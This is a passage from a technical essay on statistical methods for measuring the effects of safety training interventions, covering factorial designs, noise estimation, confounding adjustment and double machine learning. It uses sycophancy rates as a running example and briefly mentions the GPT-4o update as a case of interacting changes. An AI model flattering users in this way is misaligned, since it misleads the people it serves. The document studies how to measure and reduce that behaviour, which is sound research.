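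The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline model, with one seed, but it had no effect on average across the design's combinations. The measured pairwise interactions don't explain this difference. Those involving the gate nearly cancel, and by themselves they would predict an effect of about +0.001 on the loss for the gate alone. That is about four standard errors from the measured effect, so interactions among three or more of the changes probably matter here, although analyses of such designs usually assume they are negligible.

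Sengupta also points out that the near-zero average doesn't justify removing the gate from the best model, since nobody trained a model with the other four changes but no gate. Each switch changes more than one thing. The gate came with narrower feed-forward layers, to keep the number of active parameters similar. The experts roughly tripled the total number of parameters, so their gain may come partly from the extra capacity.

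### Estimating noise from the effects themselves

With one seed for each combination, Sengupta's design gives 16 observations for 16 coefficients, which leaves none for estimating the noise. Lenth's method, published in 1989, estimates it by assuming that most effects are zero. Under that assumption, the small estimates are mostly noise, so their spread indicates how large the noise is.

For Sengupta's first seed, the median size of the 15 estimates, ignoring their signs, is 0.0094. Multiplying by 1.5, which roughly converts a median size into a standard deviation for normally distributed noise, gives 0.0141. The method discards estimates larger than 2.5 times this value, which removes those for the experts, Muon and the hybrid. The median size of the other 12 is 0.0068, and multiplying by 1.5 again gives a standard error of 0.0102 for each effect.

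That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.020 for a single run. Sengupta repeated the runs and found a standard deviation of 0.0036, so Lenth's method had overestimated it by a factor of about six because it counted many small but real effects as noise. With the inflated estimate, only the three largest effects stood out. The repeated runs also confirmed the effect of the extra normalisation and several interactions.

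Lenth's method suits a long list of speculative candidates better than a short list of changes that have worked before. Sengupta's candidates were all published improvements, so it isn't surprising that few of their effects were zero. A safety team that has already dropped its weaker ideas should expect the same problem and include some repeated runs.

### Effects that change with the length of training

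Teams often screen interventions in short runs to save money. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, tested how well the results of short runs carry over to longer ones. The study comprised 613 runs, including follow-up experiments. Its main design used 16 combinations of five training settings, with the same kind of defining relation as Sengupta's. The outcome was again a form of loss, in bits per byte, and not safety. A positive effect means that the higher setting made the model worse:

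| Higher setting | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| Depth | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Width | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Learning rate | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| Share of training spent lowering the learning rate | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

The harm from extra width almost disappeared when training time increased from two to ten minutes. This is likely because larger models and larger batches complete fewer updates in a fixed time, which matters less in longer runs. The first column comes from one seed and the others from five seeds per combination. In the five-seed runs, the first four effects remained distinguishable from zero after a correction for multiple tests, and the fifth did not. Chavarro Polania concludes that the fifth effect did not replicate, but the five-seed runs also trained for longer,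 so the effect may have been real at two minutes.

The best recipe also changed. A larger model with an intermediate width, which was not among the original 16 combinations, did worse than the best of them at ten minutes but better at 60 minutes. On a second computer with a different graphics processor, the best combination from the original screen came last among four recipes, while a recipe that Chavarro Polania had chosen in advance as a poor control came second.

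There is no comparable evidence on how the effects of safety interventions change with the length of training. But a team that screens 15 interventions in short fine-tuning runs should retest the promising ones at the training length it plans to use, because an early advantage may disappear with longer training.

Published factorial experiments on safety training are hard to find, if any exist. The closest studies vary something other than safety training. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) crosses the share of "high-alignment" agents in a group (five levels from 0 to 100 per cent) with the language they use (Japanese or English). The effect of the share reversed between the two languages, so an average over both would have hidden it. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, and none of the four hypotheses from their pilot study held up, so the finding needs replication.

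*Composable Interventions for Language Models*, from 2024, tested 310 compositions of methods that edit a model's knowledge, compress the model or make it unlearn something. Compression made editing and unlearning less effective, and the results depended on the order of the methods. Recording only whether each intervention is on or off doesn't specify an order, so a team that applies interventions one after another has to fix the order in advance or include it as a factor in the design.

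### The dispute over interactions

Researchers have disagreed since the 1930s about whether a main effect is worth estimating when interventions interact. Walwyn and colleagues trace the objection to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who argued in 1935 that experimenters want to know the effect of a treatment with the others held at a particular setting. That effect can differ greatly from the main effect, and an experiment may be too small to detect the interaction that causes the difference.

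Suppose the data filter lowers sycophancy by four points when used alone, but this effect shrinks by half a point for each other intervention in the run. An average run in the planned design includes seven others, so the filter's main effect would be −4 + 7 × 0.5, or −0.5 points, and the team might discard an intervention that works well alone.

The same mistake is common in economics. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments that leading journals published between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used a "short model", which leaves out the interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues included the interactions, more than half of those experiments' results were no longer statistically significant. Some of those effects may still be real, because a model with interactions estimates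 the effect of a treatment alone, and its estimates are less precise.

When the model includes all interactions, the estimated effect of one intervention alone is less precise than its estimated main effect. With two interventions, its variance is twice as large because it uses only half of the runs. With three, its variance is four times as large.

For a longer list, a team could allow for pairwise interactions and assume that all higher-order interactions are zero. The effect of one intervention alone is then its main effect minus its k − 1 pairwise interactions. In a design that separates all of these, each of the k estimates has a variance of 4σ²/N, so the estimated effect of the intervention alone has a variance of 4kσ²/N. With separate arms, the variance is 2σ² × (k + 1)/N. For 15 interventions and 96 runs, the standard error would be 2.3 points with separate arms and 3.2 points with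 the factorial design, even if 96 runs could separate all the pairs. Separate arms are therefore the better design if the team wants the effect of each intervention alone and can't rule out interactions.

The case for factorial designs is that developers rarely ship one intervention alone. Yates replied to Neyman that only a factorial experiment can reveal whether interactions exist. He wrote that an experimenter who varies one factor and guesses the levels of the others is "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich". Ronald Fisher, who developed the method, added that a conclusion has a wider basis if it holds while other conditions vary.

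A trial that Walwyn and colleagues reanalyse supports Yates. The researchers sent smokers text messages to help them quit, some meant to strengthen their capability to stop and others to give them more opportunity. One month later, 41 per cent of the smokers who received neither kind had stopped, compared with 43 per cent in each group that received only one kind and 31 per cent of those who received both. With about 330 people in each group, the gains of two points could easily be chance, but the fall of 12 points is over three standard errors. If each kind had been tested in a separate trial, neither would have appeared harmful, and a health service might have sent both. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI suspected that its changes had interacted in a similar way.

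In other cases the effects add up. The ISIS-2 trial assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, and the benefits of the two drugs were largely independent. The trial could use all its patients to estimate each drug's effect, and each drug's main effect was close to its effect when given alone.

The team should choose its estimand and its model before it sees the results, rather than test for interactions first and drop them from the model if the test is not significant. Walwyn and colleagues cite work showing that this two-stage procedure produces more false positives than the stated threshold allows, and that its estimates can be biased even if there is no interaction.

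Whether interventions interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. If two interventions each halve the odds of a sycophantic answer, the first lowers the rate from 30 to 17.6 per cent and the second lowers it from 17.6 to 9.7 per cent. The second seems less effective in percentage points when the first is present, but there is no interaction in log-odds.

A reasonable compromise is to split the budget. The team could run each of the 32 combinations with two seeds, which gives a standard error of 1 point for each main effect. It could then use the remaining 32 runs to compare the recipe it wants to ship with the control, with 16 runs for each. That comparison has a standard error of 1.4 points and makes no assumption about interactions.

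### Incompatible interventions and limits on combinations

A factorial design requires interventions that can be combined in one run, and some can't be. For example, the team can't both delete all the flattering examples from the training data and rewrite them. It can instead use a single factor with three settings: leave the examples alone, delete them or rewrite them. Each setting gets 32 of the 96 runs, so the standard error for the effect of deleting the examples, compared with leaving them alone, is 1 point instead of 0.82. The simple rules for choosing which fraction of the combinations to run no longer apply directly, and the team would need software to search for a nearly balanced set.

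Other combinations are possible but may cause training to fail. If the team discards failed runs, the remaining runs no longer form a balanced design, and an intervention may look better because its worst combinations are missing. Before committing its budget, the team can check for such failures with a few short test runs of the most extreme combinations, including the one with every intervention on.

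A developer may also want to avoid training runs that combine many interventions, because the resulting models are unlike any it would release. In the design for 15 interventions, 30 of the 32 combinations include seven or eight interventions, one includes none, and one includes all 15.

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, develop designs in which every run has exactly the same number of interventions on. Their application is to prompts for a language model that solves mathematics problems, where each component might help but long prompts can reduce accuracy. Ordinary factorial designs, full or fractional, don't meet such a constraint. Xie and colleagues look for balance in two counts. With n runs, p interventions and k of them on in each run, the average intervention appears in

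r = n × k / p

runs, and the average pair appears together in

λ = n × k × (k − 1) / (p × (p − 1))

runs. In the example, with three of the 15 interventions on in each run, r is 19.2 and λ is about 2.7. Since these are not whole numbers, the best the team can hope for is that each intervention appears 19 or 20 times and each pair two or three times. With 105 runs, exact balance would be possible, at 21 and 3. If effects add up, the difference between two interventions would have a standard error of about 1.4 points with 96 runs, compared with 2.3 for separate arms of six runs.

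If every run has exactly three interventions on, the data can't distinguish between interventions that each lower the rate by one point and useless interventions applied to a model whose baseline rate is three points lower. The design can rank the interventions, but the team has to add some control runs to learn whether any of them works.

Researchers can also draw the combinations at random. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, analyse designs that include each intervention with a chosen probability, independently of the others. They prove that a probability of one half is close to optimal, whether the statistical model includes only main effects or also interactions up to some fixed order. If the average number of interventions per run is limited and their effects are additive, giving every intervention the same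 probability is close to optimal.

Random draws are slightly less precise than a planned fraction, because chance leaves the columns somewhat unbalanced. In a simulation with eight treatments and 64 observations, Shyamal and colleagues found an average squared error of 0.16 for random draws and 0.14 for a planned fraction. Their method comes from cell biology, where researchers often can't control which combination each cell receives. A team that trains models can choose exactly which interventions each run receives, so it has less reason to leave the combinations to chance. But random draws work with any number of runs and any limit on combinations.

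Chavarro Polania compared a planned screen of 16 combinations with random search, which trained 16 randomly drawn recipes and kept the best. In three of five attempts, random search's best recipe did at least as well as the best one from the original screen. Chavarro Polania argues for the planned design because random search doesn't identify which settings matter. That is true when random search is used only to pick the best recipe, but a regression on all the randomly drawn runs could estimate the settings' effects too.

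For the example study, the choice comes down to how many other interventions should be present when the team measures an effect. The standard errors below assume 96 runs and effects that add up:

| Design | Other interventions on, on average | Standard error of one effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arms, 6 runs each | 0 | 2.31 |
| Separate arms, 5 runs each and 21 controls | 0 | 1.99 |
| Random draws, probability 0.2 | 2.8 | about 1.1 |
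| Random draws, probability 0.5 | 7 | about 0.9 |
| 32 planned combinations, 3 seeds each | 7 | 0.82 |

Including each intervention with probability 0.2 puts three in an average run and still gives a standard error half that of separate arms. If the filter's effect shrinks by half a point for each other intervention present, its average effect in this design would be −2.6 points, much closer to its effect alone than the −0.5 points in the planned design. All these designs use more runs than interventions, whereas supersaturated designs use fewer and can work only if most of the interventions have no effect.

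## Adjusting for measured differences when interventions were not randomised

Most teams already have results that did not come from an experiment. Developers keep records of past training runs, and anyone can download released models and test them. These archives cost little and can be much larger than a study of 96 runs, but nobody assigned the interventions at random. For example, newer models tend to receive newer interventions and to start from better base models, the general-purpose models that developers then fine-tune. A model's size, developer, date and training compute can also affect both its interventions and its behaviour, so all are potential confounders.

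A fine-tuned model's behaviour can depend more on its base model than on its fine-tuning. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. They mapped 757 of them by the probabilities each assigned to a common set of texts, and the models clustered almost perfectly by base model but only weakly by training data. Harada and colleagues controlled which base model was trained on which dataset, so they could compare datasets without confusing their effects with differences between base models. They warn, however, that studies of public models often favour certain model families. Most of their outcomes measure capability rather than safety.

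### A useless intervention that seems to work

Suppose an archive holds 100 runs of a large model and 100 of a small one. The large model fails a safety test on 20 per cent of prompts and the small one on 40 per cent. Engineers applied an intervention in 80 of the large model's runs and 20 of the small model's, and the intervention has no effect on either model's failure rate.

| | Large model | Small model | All runs |
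|---|---|---|---|
| With the intervention | 20% (80 runs) | 40% (20 runs) | 24% |
| Without it | 20% (20 runs) | 40% (80 runs) | 36% |

The raw comparison shows a benefit of 12 percentage points. Within each size, there is none.

Comparing within sizes still assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding. If the engineers also saved the intervention for their most careful projects, and nobody recorded which those were, the comparison would be biased. Unmeasured confounders like this require other methods.

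Adjustment also reduces precision. If runs of the same size vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the adjusted estimate has a standard error of 0.71 points, compared with 0.57 for an experiment with 100 runs on each side, balanced by size. The archive's 200 runs give about as much precision as 128 randomised runs, because within each size one side of the comparison has only 20 runs.

### Modelling the outcome, the assignment or both

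A table like this stops working with ten covariates (recorded features of a run), because most combinations of them occur once or never. The team then needs a model to estimate outcomes for the combinations with too little data.

Regression adjustment models the outcome. Let μ₁(x) be the expected failure rate of runs with features x that received the intervention, and μ₀(x) the rate of those that did not. The team fits both functions, predicts both rates for every run in the archive, and averages the difference:

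ATE = E[μ₁(X) − μ₀(X)]

In the example, the two predictions agree at 20 for large models and at 40 for small ones, so the estimate is zero.

Propensity weighting models the assignment instead. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a run with features x received the intervention, here 0.8 for large models and 0.2 for small ones. Each run counts in inverse proportion to the probability of what happened to it:

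ATE = E[A × Y / e(X)] − E[(1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(X))]

The 20 small runs with the intervention each get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so they represent all 100 small runs. The 80 large runs with the intervention each get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so they represent all 100 large runs. The weighted averages with and without the intervention are both 30 per cent, so the apparent benefit disappears.

Each method fails if its one model is wrong. The doubly robust score uses both models, starting from the regression prediction and correcting it with the weighted prediction errors:

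ψ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + A × (Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − A) × (Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

The estimate is the average of ψ over all runs. Suppose the outcome model ignores size and predicts 24 per cent for every run with the intervention and 36 per cent for every run without it, so the regression part is −12. Among runs with the intervention, the actual rate is 4 points below the prediction for large models and 16 points above it for small ones. After weighting, these errors add 6 points to the estimate. The errors among the other runs add another 6, which brings the total to zero, the correct value. The estimate is also correct if the propensities are wrong but the outcome model is right, because the prediction errors then average zero whatever their weights. If the propensities and the outcome model both ignore size, the estimate stays at −12.

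In practice both models will be slightly wrong. Prediction methods often pull their estimates towards an average, which is called regularisation, because this makes predictions from limited data more accurate. Suppose the outcome model pulls its predictions a tenth of the way towards the average of their arm, and the propensity model pulls its probabilities a tenth of the way towards one half, to 0.77 and 0.23. The table shows the effect that each method would report for the useless intervention, ignoring chance:

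| Method | Both models 10% off | Both models 5% off |
|---|---|---|
| Regression adjustment | −1.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Propensity weighting | −1.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Doubly robust score | −0.22 points | −0.06 points |

Halving the errors halves the bias of the first two methods but cuts that of the doubly robust score to about a quarter. Write ê and μ̂₁ for the fitted models. The bias in the estimated average outcome with the intervention is

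E[(e(X) − ê(X)) × (μ₁(X) − μ̂₁(X)) / ê(X)]

The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small when both are small and zero when either is zero. The standard error shrinks like 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible next to it if each model's error shrinks somewhat faster than 1/n^(1/4). Flexible machine learning methods can often achieve this in large samples, but an archive of 200 runs is not a large sample, and a simple model may do better.

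### Double machine learning

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) turned this into a general procedure. The functions that the team has to predict along the way, such as the propensity, are nuisance functions, because the team needs them but isn't interested in them. The most familiar version assumes that the intervention shifts the outcome by the same amount θ in every kind of run:

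Y = θ × A + g(X) + noise

Here g(X) is whatever the covariates contribute. The team estimates θ as follows:

1. Split the runs into, say, five groups.
2. For each group, use the other four to train one model that predicts the outcome from the covariates and another that predicts the intervention from the covariates.
3. For every run in the group, subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves an outcome residual and an intervention residual.
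4. Pool the residuals from all five groups and regress the outcome residuals on the intervention residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

Cross-fitting means training the prediction models on runs other than the ones they predict. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, so without cross-fitting its residuals would be too small and the noise could distort the estimate. Runs that started from the same intermediate model share some noise, so they should go into the same group. Otherwise, the prediction models will still be trained on some of the noise in the runs they predict.

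To see how the slope removes confounding, suppose the intervention in the example really lowers the failure rate by 5 percentage points, from 20 to 15 per cent for large models and from 40 to 35 per cent for small ones. The raw comparison would show a benefit of 17 points. Because 80 per cent of large runs and 20 per cent of small runs had the intervention, the best prediction of the failure rate from size alone is 16 per cent for a large model and 39 per cent for a small one.

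| Kind of run | Outcome residual | Intervention residual |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with | 15 − 16 = −1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Large, without | 20 − 16 = 4 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Small, with | 35 − 39 = −4 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Small, without | 40 − 39 = 1 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

In every row, the outcome residual is −5 times the intervention residual, so the slope is −5.

If the effect differs between kinds of run, the slope is a weighted average of those effects, with each run weighted by e(x) × (1 − e(x)). Runs of a kind that received the intervention about half the time get the most weight, and runs of a kind that nearly always received it get very little. The team may want a different average. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applies the procedure to the average treatment effect and to the average effect among the units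 that received the treatment. To estimate the average treatment effect, the team cross-fits the doubly robust score instead of regressing residuals.

Both the doubly robust score and cross-fitting help. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with 10,000 repetitions in which the combination had an average bias of 47, while the estimates had a standard deviation of 627. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.5 per cent of the time. Without cross-fitting, the doubly robust score had a bias of 142, and its intervals contained the true effect 91.1 per cent of the time. The other two methods used cross-fitting without the doubly robust score. Regression adjustment had a bias of 595 and intervals that contained the true effect 83.4 per cent of the time, and propensity weighting had a bias of 756 and intervals that did so 85.1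 per cent of the time. The gains in an archive of training runs could be larger or smaller than in this simulation.

Developers can use the same procedure for choices they make after training. A prompt looks better than it is if people tried it mainly on easy questions, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*. They used double machine learning to separate the effect of a prompt from the characteristics of the question, then searched for prompts with a large estimated effect. When they replaced the causal model with an ordinary predictive one, the search found worse prompts, especially for hard questions. They measured only capabilities, in mathematics, charts and data analysis.

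### Choosing what to adjust for

An archive may record a hundred features of each run, too many to include in a regression on 200 runs. A common remedy is the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. Using it means assuming that only a few features matter, the same kind of sparsity assumption some studies make about the interventions themselves. An analyst might use the lasso to find the features that predict the outcome and then adjust only for those.

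Selecting covariates with the lasso can leave out a confounder. In the *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) to their work on the problem, Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen explain why, using the case of a single covariate, where the lasso works like a strict significance test. Suppose engineers chose a high learning rate in 90 of the 100 runs with some intervention and in only 10 of the 100 runs without it. A high learning rate raises the failure rate by 1.5 points, and runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. The estimated effect of the learning rate then has a standard error of 0.94, so the learning rate will usually fail the test and the lasso will drop it. The intervention's estimated effect will then include 80 per cent of the 1.5 points, a bias of 1.2 points. Its standard error in the regression is only 0.57, and its 95 per cent interval contains the true effect 44 per cent of the time.

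A lasso that predicts the outcome can easily drop the learning rate, but one that predicts the intervention will keep it. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, therefore select covariates twice, a method they call post-double-selection. One lasso predicts the outcome from the covariates and another predicts the intervention. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on the intervention and every covariate that either lasso kept. Any covariate that both lassos drop is only weakly related to the outcome and the intervention, so omitting it does little harm, again because two small quantities multiply. In the example, the standard error rises from 0.57 to 0.94 points. The smaller figure understated the uncertainty, because the archive has little information about the intervention apart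 from the learning rate.

Adjusting for an extra covariate can create bias where there was none if the intervention changed that covariate. For example, an analyst may want to adjust for capability after training, to compare equally capable models. Suppose an intervention makes a model more capable but has no effect on its failure rate. Half of all runs get better data, for reasons that nobody recorded, and the better data makes a model more capable and lowers its failure rate from 40 to 20 per cent. A model scores high on the capability test if it had the intervention, the better data or both.

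The failure rate averages 30 per cent both with and without the intervention. But among the high-scoring models, those without the intervention must all have had the better data, so their failure rate averages 20 per cent. Only half of those with the intervention had the better data, so theirs averages 30 per cent. The useless intervention therefore seems to raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points. Random assignment wouldn't prevent this bias, because the analyst introduces it afterwards by comparing only high-scoring models.

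Archives of released models can have this bias built in. If developers release only models that pass a capability test, a comparison of released models includes only those that passed, whether or not the regression includes capability. Internal records that include failed runs are less prone to this bias.

Harada and colleagues measured another tempting covariate, how much fine-tuning changed the weights in a model's middle layers. Models improved more when this change was larger, and the correlation was stronger than for the early or late layers. An analyst who wants to know how a dataset affects performance shouldn't adjust for this change, because the dataset may improve the model by changing those weights. Harada and colleagues also found that datasets worked better if the base model already predicted their text well. The team can measure this before training, but that doesn't always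 make it safe to adjust for. If the intervention is a new way to update the weights on a given dataset, the team can adjust for how well the base model predicts the text. If the intervention is the choice of dataset, that choice affects how well the base model predicts the text, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. The decision to adjust depends on whether the intervention could have changed the covariate, which the date of the measurement helps to determine but doesn't settle.

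### Archives with several interventions

A natural way to estimate several effects is to put all the interventions into one regression, together with the covariates. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) shows that even if the covariates capture all the confounding, the coefficient of one intervention can include part of the effects of the others.

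Suppose some runs in an archive used a data filter, others rewrote the data, and the rest did neither:

| | Neither | Filter | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 80 runs, 20% fail | 10 runs, 20% fail | 10 runs, 10% fail |
| Small model | 10 runs, 40% fail | 45 runs, 40% fail | 45 runs, 40% fail |

The filter has no effect on the failure rate. Rewriting lowers the rate by 10 points for large models and has no effect for small ones. But in a regression with one coefficient each for the filter, rewriting and model size, the filter appears to lower the failure rate by 2.3 points.

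The error comes from forcing rewriting to have the same effect on both models, which the regression estimates as a reduction of 4.1 points. The small models' failure rate stays at 40 per cent with rewriting, so the regression can fit that reduction only by overestimating their baseline, at 42.9 per cent. There are only ten small runs with neither intervention, too few to keep the estimated baseline at 40. The filter then appears to reduce the small models' failure rate, although the rate is 40 per cent with or without it.

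Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found very little contamination when they reanalysed Project STAR, an education experiment. Contamination became sizeable when treatment effects varied together with the probability of receiving the treatments, as in the example. Archives of training runs could easily meet this condition, because engineers tend to use an intervention where they expect it to work. Effects also vary between base models. Harada and colleagues found that the same two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another.

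One of the three remedies that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues discuss is a new estimator that averages the effects with weights chosen for precision. Simpler fixes are enough in this example. The team can give each intervention a separate coefficient for each model size and then average over sizes, or drop the runs with rewriting and compare the runs that used only the filter with those that used neither intervention. Both fixes give an estimated effect of zero for the filter.

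Positivity becomes harder to satisfy as the number of interventions grows. Suppose each small model receives each of 15 interventions independently with a probability of 20 per cent. The probability that a model receives one particular set of five interventions and no others is 0.2⁵ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. Researchers therefore could not expect to measure the performance of that combination directly from an archive of past runs.

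The team can instead estimate one effect at a time and treat the other 14 interventions as covariates, as long as the intervention being studied did not cause them. This requires only that each intervention was sometimes on and sometimes off among otherwise similar runs. That condition fails if engineers copy whole recipes from one project to the next. If every run had either both the filter and the rewriting or neither, the two are aliases, and no adjustment can separate their effects.

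Before trusting an estimate, the team should look at the weights. A useful summary is the effective number of runs, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each run's weight. In the first example, the 100 runs with the intervention have an effective number of 64. If engineers had used the intervention on 98 large models and two small ones, the effective number would be about 8, because the two small models would have to represent all 100 small models.

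Exact repetition is rarer still if the intervention is a text or a dataset. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) gives the example of course descriptions, almost none of which occur twice. It replaces the effect of one exact text with the effect of a feature, such as formality. Each text has a score for the feature, between a small positive number and one minus that number. The method compares outcomes when the mix of existing texts shifts towards high scores with outcomes when it shifts towards low scores, so the comparison stays within the range of texts that occurred. A team could use the same approach to estimate what happens when training sets become more candid. The answer would describe a change in general practice, however, and the team would still have to test the particular dataset it wants to use.

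### CausalMix: a case with little to adjust

*CAUSALMIX* by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) may be the most direct application to training so far. It uses double machine learning to decide how much of each kind of data a model should train on. The team fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times, on 100,000 examples each time, varying the mixture of coding, instruction-following, mathematics, knowledge and safety data. The outcome was an average over six areas. Five measured capability, and the sixth was safety, measured in this average by TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully.

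For each run, Tang and colleagues first drew a pool of candidate examples and recorded three covariates: how hard the text was to predict, how complex the reasoning was, and how well written it was. They then drew a mixture at random and sampled the training set from the pool accordingly. With T for the shares of the five kinds of data, their model of the score is approximately

Y = g(X) + θ(X) · log(T)

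The effects θ(X) can differ between pools. The method predicts the score and the log shares from the covariates, with cross-fitting. It then relates the score residuals to the log-share residuals using a causal forest, which is built from decision trees.

Tang and colleagues used the estimates to choose a mixture for training a seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples. One version averaged the 100 best of 100,000 simulated mixtures. The resulting model scored 62.28 on the tests that had guided the choice, against 60.02 for a model trained on equal shares. The gain came from coding, which rose from 53.6 to 64.4, and safety, from 53.5 to 61.0, while the other four areas fell slightly. On tests that had not guided the choice, the same model scored 47.98, below the 49.55 for equal shares.

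Tang and colleagues present the method as a way to isolate confounding, but their data had no confounding of the kind it removes. They drew the mixtures without regard to the pools or earlier results, so the covariates could predict the mixture only by chance. The adjustment could still reduce noise and let the effects vary between pools. When they left out the covariates, the larger model's score fell from 62.28 to 61.30, but the smaller model's rose from 32.81 to 33.29. They used the same seed for all training, so chance could explain differences of this size.

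The model leaves out interactions between kinds of data, so it can't represent a case where coding data helps only if there is enough mathematics data. The shares of each kind of data also have to add up to one, so raising one share always lowers others, and no single coefficient is the effect of simply adding data. If a team chose later mixtures based on earlier results, as most teams would, the random draw would no longer justify a causal reading of the estimates. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would then be only "causally motivated".

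Their results also depended on the prediction method. They scored each version by how well its estimated effects explained the outcome residuals, where higher is better. The best combination scored 0.17. Even with 512 runs, far more than most safety teams could carry out, using a random forest instead of boosted trees to predict the outcome lowered the score to −0.06.

### Adding a small experiment to an archive

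A team with an archive and a budget for a few new runs can use both. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a company wants to know which of several language models serves its users best. Users choose their own model, and whatever drives the choice may also affect how they rate the answer. The company has a large log of these ratings and a small experiment that assigned models at random. It can also run any model on any stored request to see what that model would have answered.

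Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replayed answers are enough to identify the value of each model. The experiment shows how people rate a given answer to a given request when they did not choose the model, and the replays show which answers each model would give. The log only reduces the error of the estimate. The proof assumes, among other things, that a model's answer depends on the request and not on unrecorded facts about the user, so it does not cover longer conversations.

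Their tests simulated the log and the experiment by resampling stored results. One test used summaries of news articles and measured their quality, not safety. They calculated how much quality a company would lose by following each method's recommendations instead of always picking the best model. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, the loss was 0.0170 using only the experiment and 0.0128 using only the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the loss using only the experiment fell to 0.0121, slightly lower than with the log. Even when the log had 20,000 ratings, 200 randomised ratings alone did about as well as the best method that used the log.

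Training interventions have no low-compute equivalent of the replays, because finding out how a run would have turned out with another intervention requires training another run. But the team can still use the log in a similar way, by fitting μ₁ and μ₀ to the archive, training a few new runs with the intervention assigned at random, and averaging the doubly robust score over the new runs only. Because the team set the propensity for these runs, it is known, and the estimate is unbiased for runs like them even if confounding has made the predictions from the archive very inaccurate.

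Good predictions make the estimate more precise. Suppose the team assigns the intervention by a fair coin in 48 new runs, half with the large model and half with the small one. The difference between the models raises the standard deviation of the failure rate from 4 to 10.8 points, so a plain comparison has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the archive predicts each model's failure rate correctly, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. If model size were the only covariate that mattered, the team could get the same gain by randomising separately within each model. The archive is more useful when many covariates matter and there are too few new runs to balance them all.

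The correction can also make estimates worse if the experiment is too small for the number of options. Jin and Syrgkanis found that it reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.039 when applied to predictions from the log alone, but increased it from 0.084 to 0.161 when applied to predictions from the experiment alone. With up to 20 models, each had only a small share of the randomised ratings, and the correction multiplies a prediction error by as much as 20. In a factorial design, each intervention is on in half of the runs, so the correction only doubles the errors.

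## Estimating effects when there are almost as many interventions as runs

The example study has 15 interventions and 96 runs. A team that collects ideas from papers, or lets AI agents generate them, could easily have 95 interventions. Giving each intervention its own arm would then leave only one run per arm. Treating each intervention as a switch works much better, because a design with 96 runs can balance up to 95 switches against each other, with each switch on in 48 runs. Plackett and Burman published designs of this kind in 1946.

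### Why accuracy collapses

The table shows how the standard errors, in percentage points, change as the list of interventions grows and the number of runs stays at 96. The figures for switches assume that the interventions' effects add together.

| Interventions | Runs per arm | One effect, separate arms | One effect, switches | Predicted rate of one combination, switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
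| 15 | 6 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 31 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 47 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 95 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Adding switches doesn't make the estimate for any single switch less precise. But to predict how a model with a particular combination of switches will behave, a team has to add up all the effects, and their errors add up too. With 95 switches, the prediction is no more precise than the score of a single run.

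Kramer and colleagues prove a limit of order k/n on squared error for both ways of assigning interventions. With one intervention per run, the limit applies to the estimated mean outcome of a typical option. With switches, it applies to the predicted outcome of a whole combination, whose squared error contains k separate errors of order 1/n each.

For studies that test one intervention per run, with k interventions and n runs, their proof shows that when k is at least 32, the worst-case error of any method is at least a constant times k/n, or at least that constant if k exceeds n. This holds even if every intervention is equally likely to be assigned and nothing confounds the comparison, so better randomisation can't remove this limit. A team that doubles both its number of runs and its number of interventions faces the same lower bound on error.

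Testing 95 switches in 96 runs leaves no runs for estimating the noise, and it mixes the 4,465 pairwise interactions into the estimates of the main effects.

### Sparse effects and sparse confounders

A team can beat the k/n limit if it assumes that most of its interventions do nothing. Post-double-selection relies on a different sparsity assumption, that only a few of the recorded features of a run matter for confounding. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, an archive might record a hundred features, of which only two matter for confounding, while all 15 interventions work. Random assignment removes the need to assume anything about confounders, but it provides no evidence about how many interventions work.

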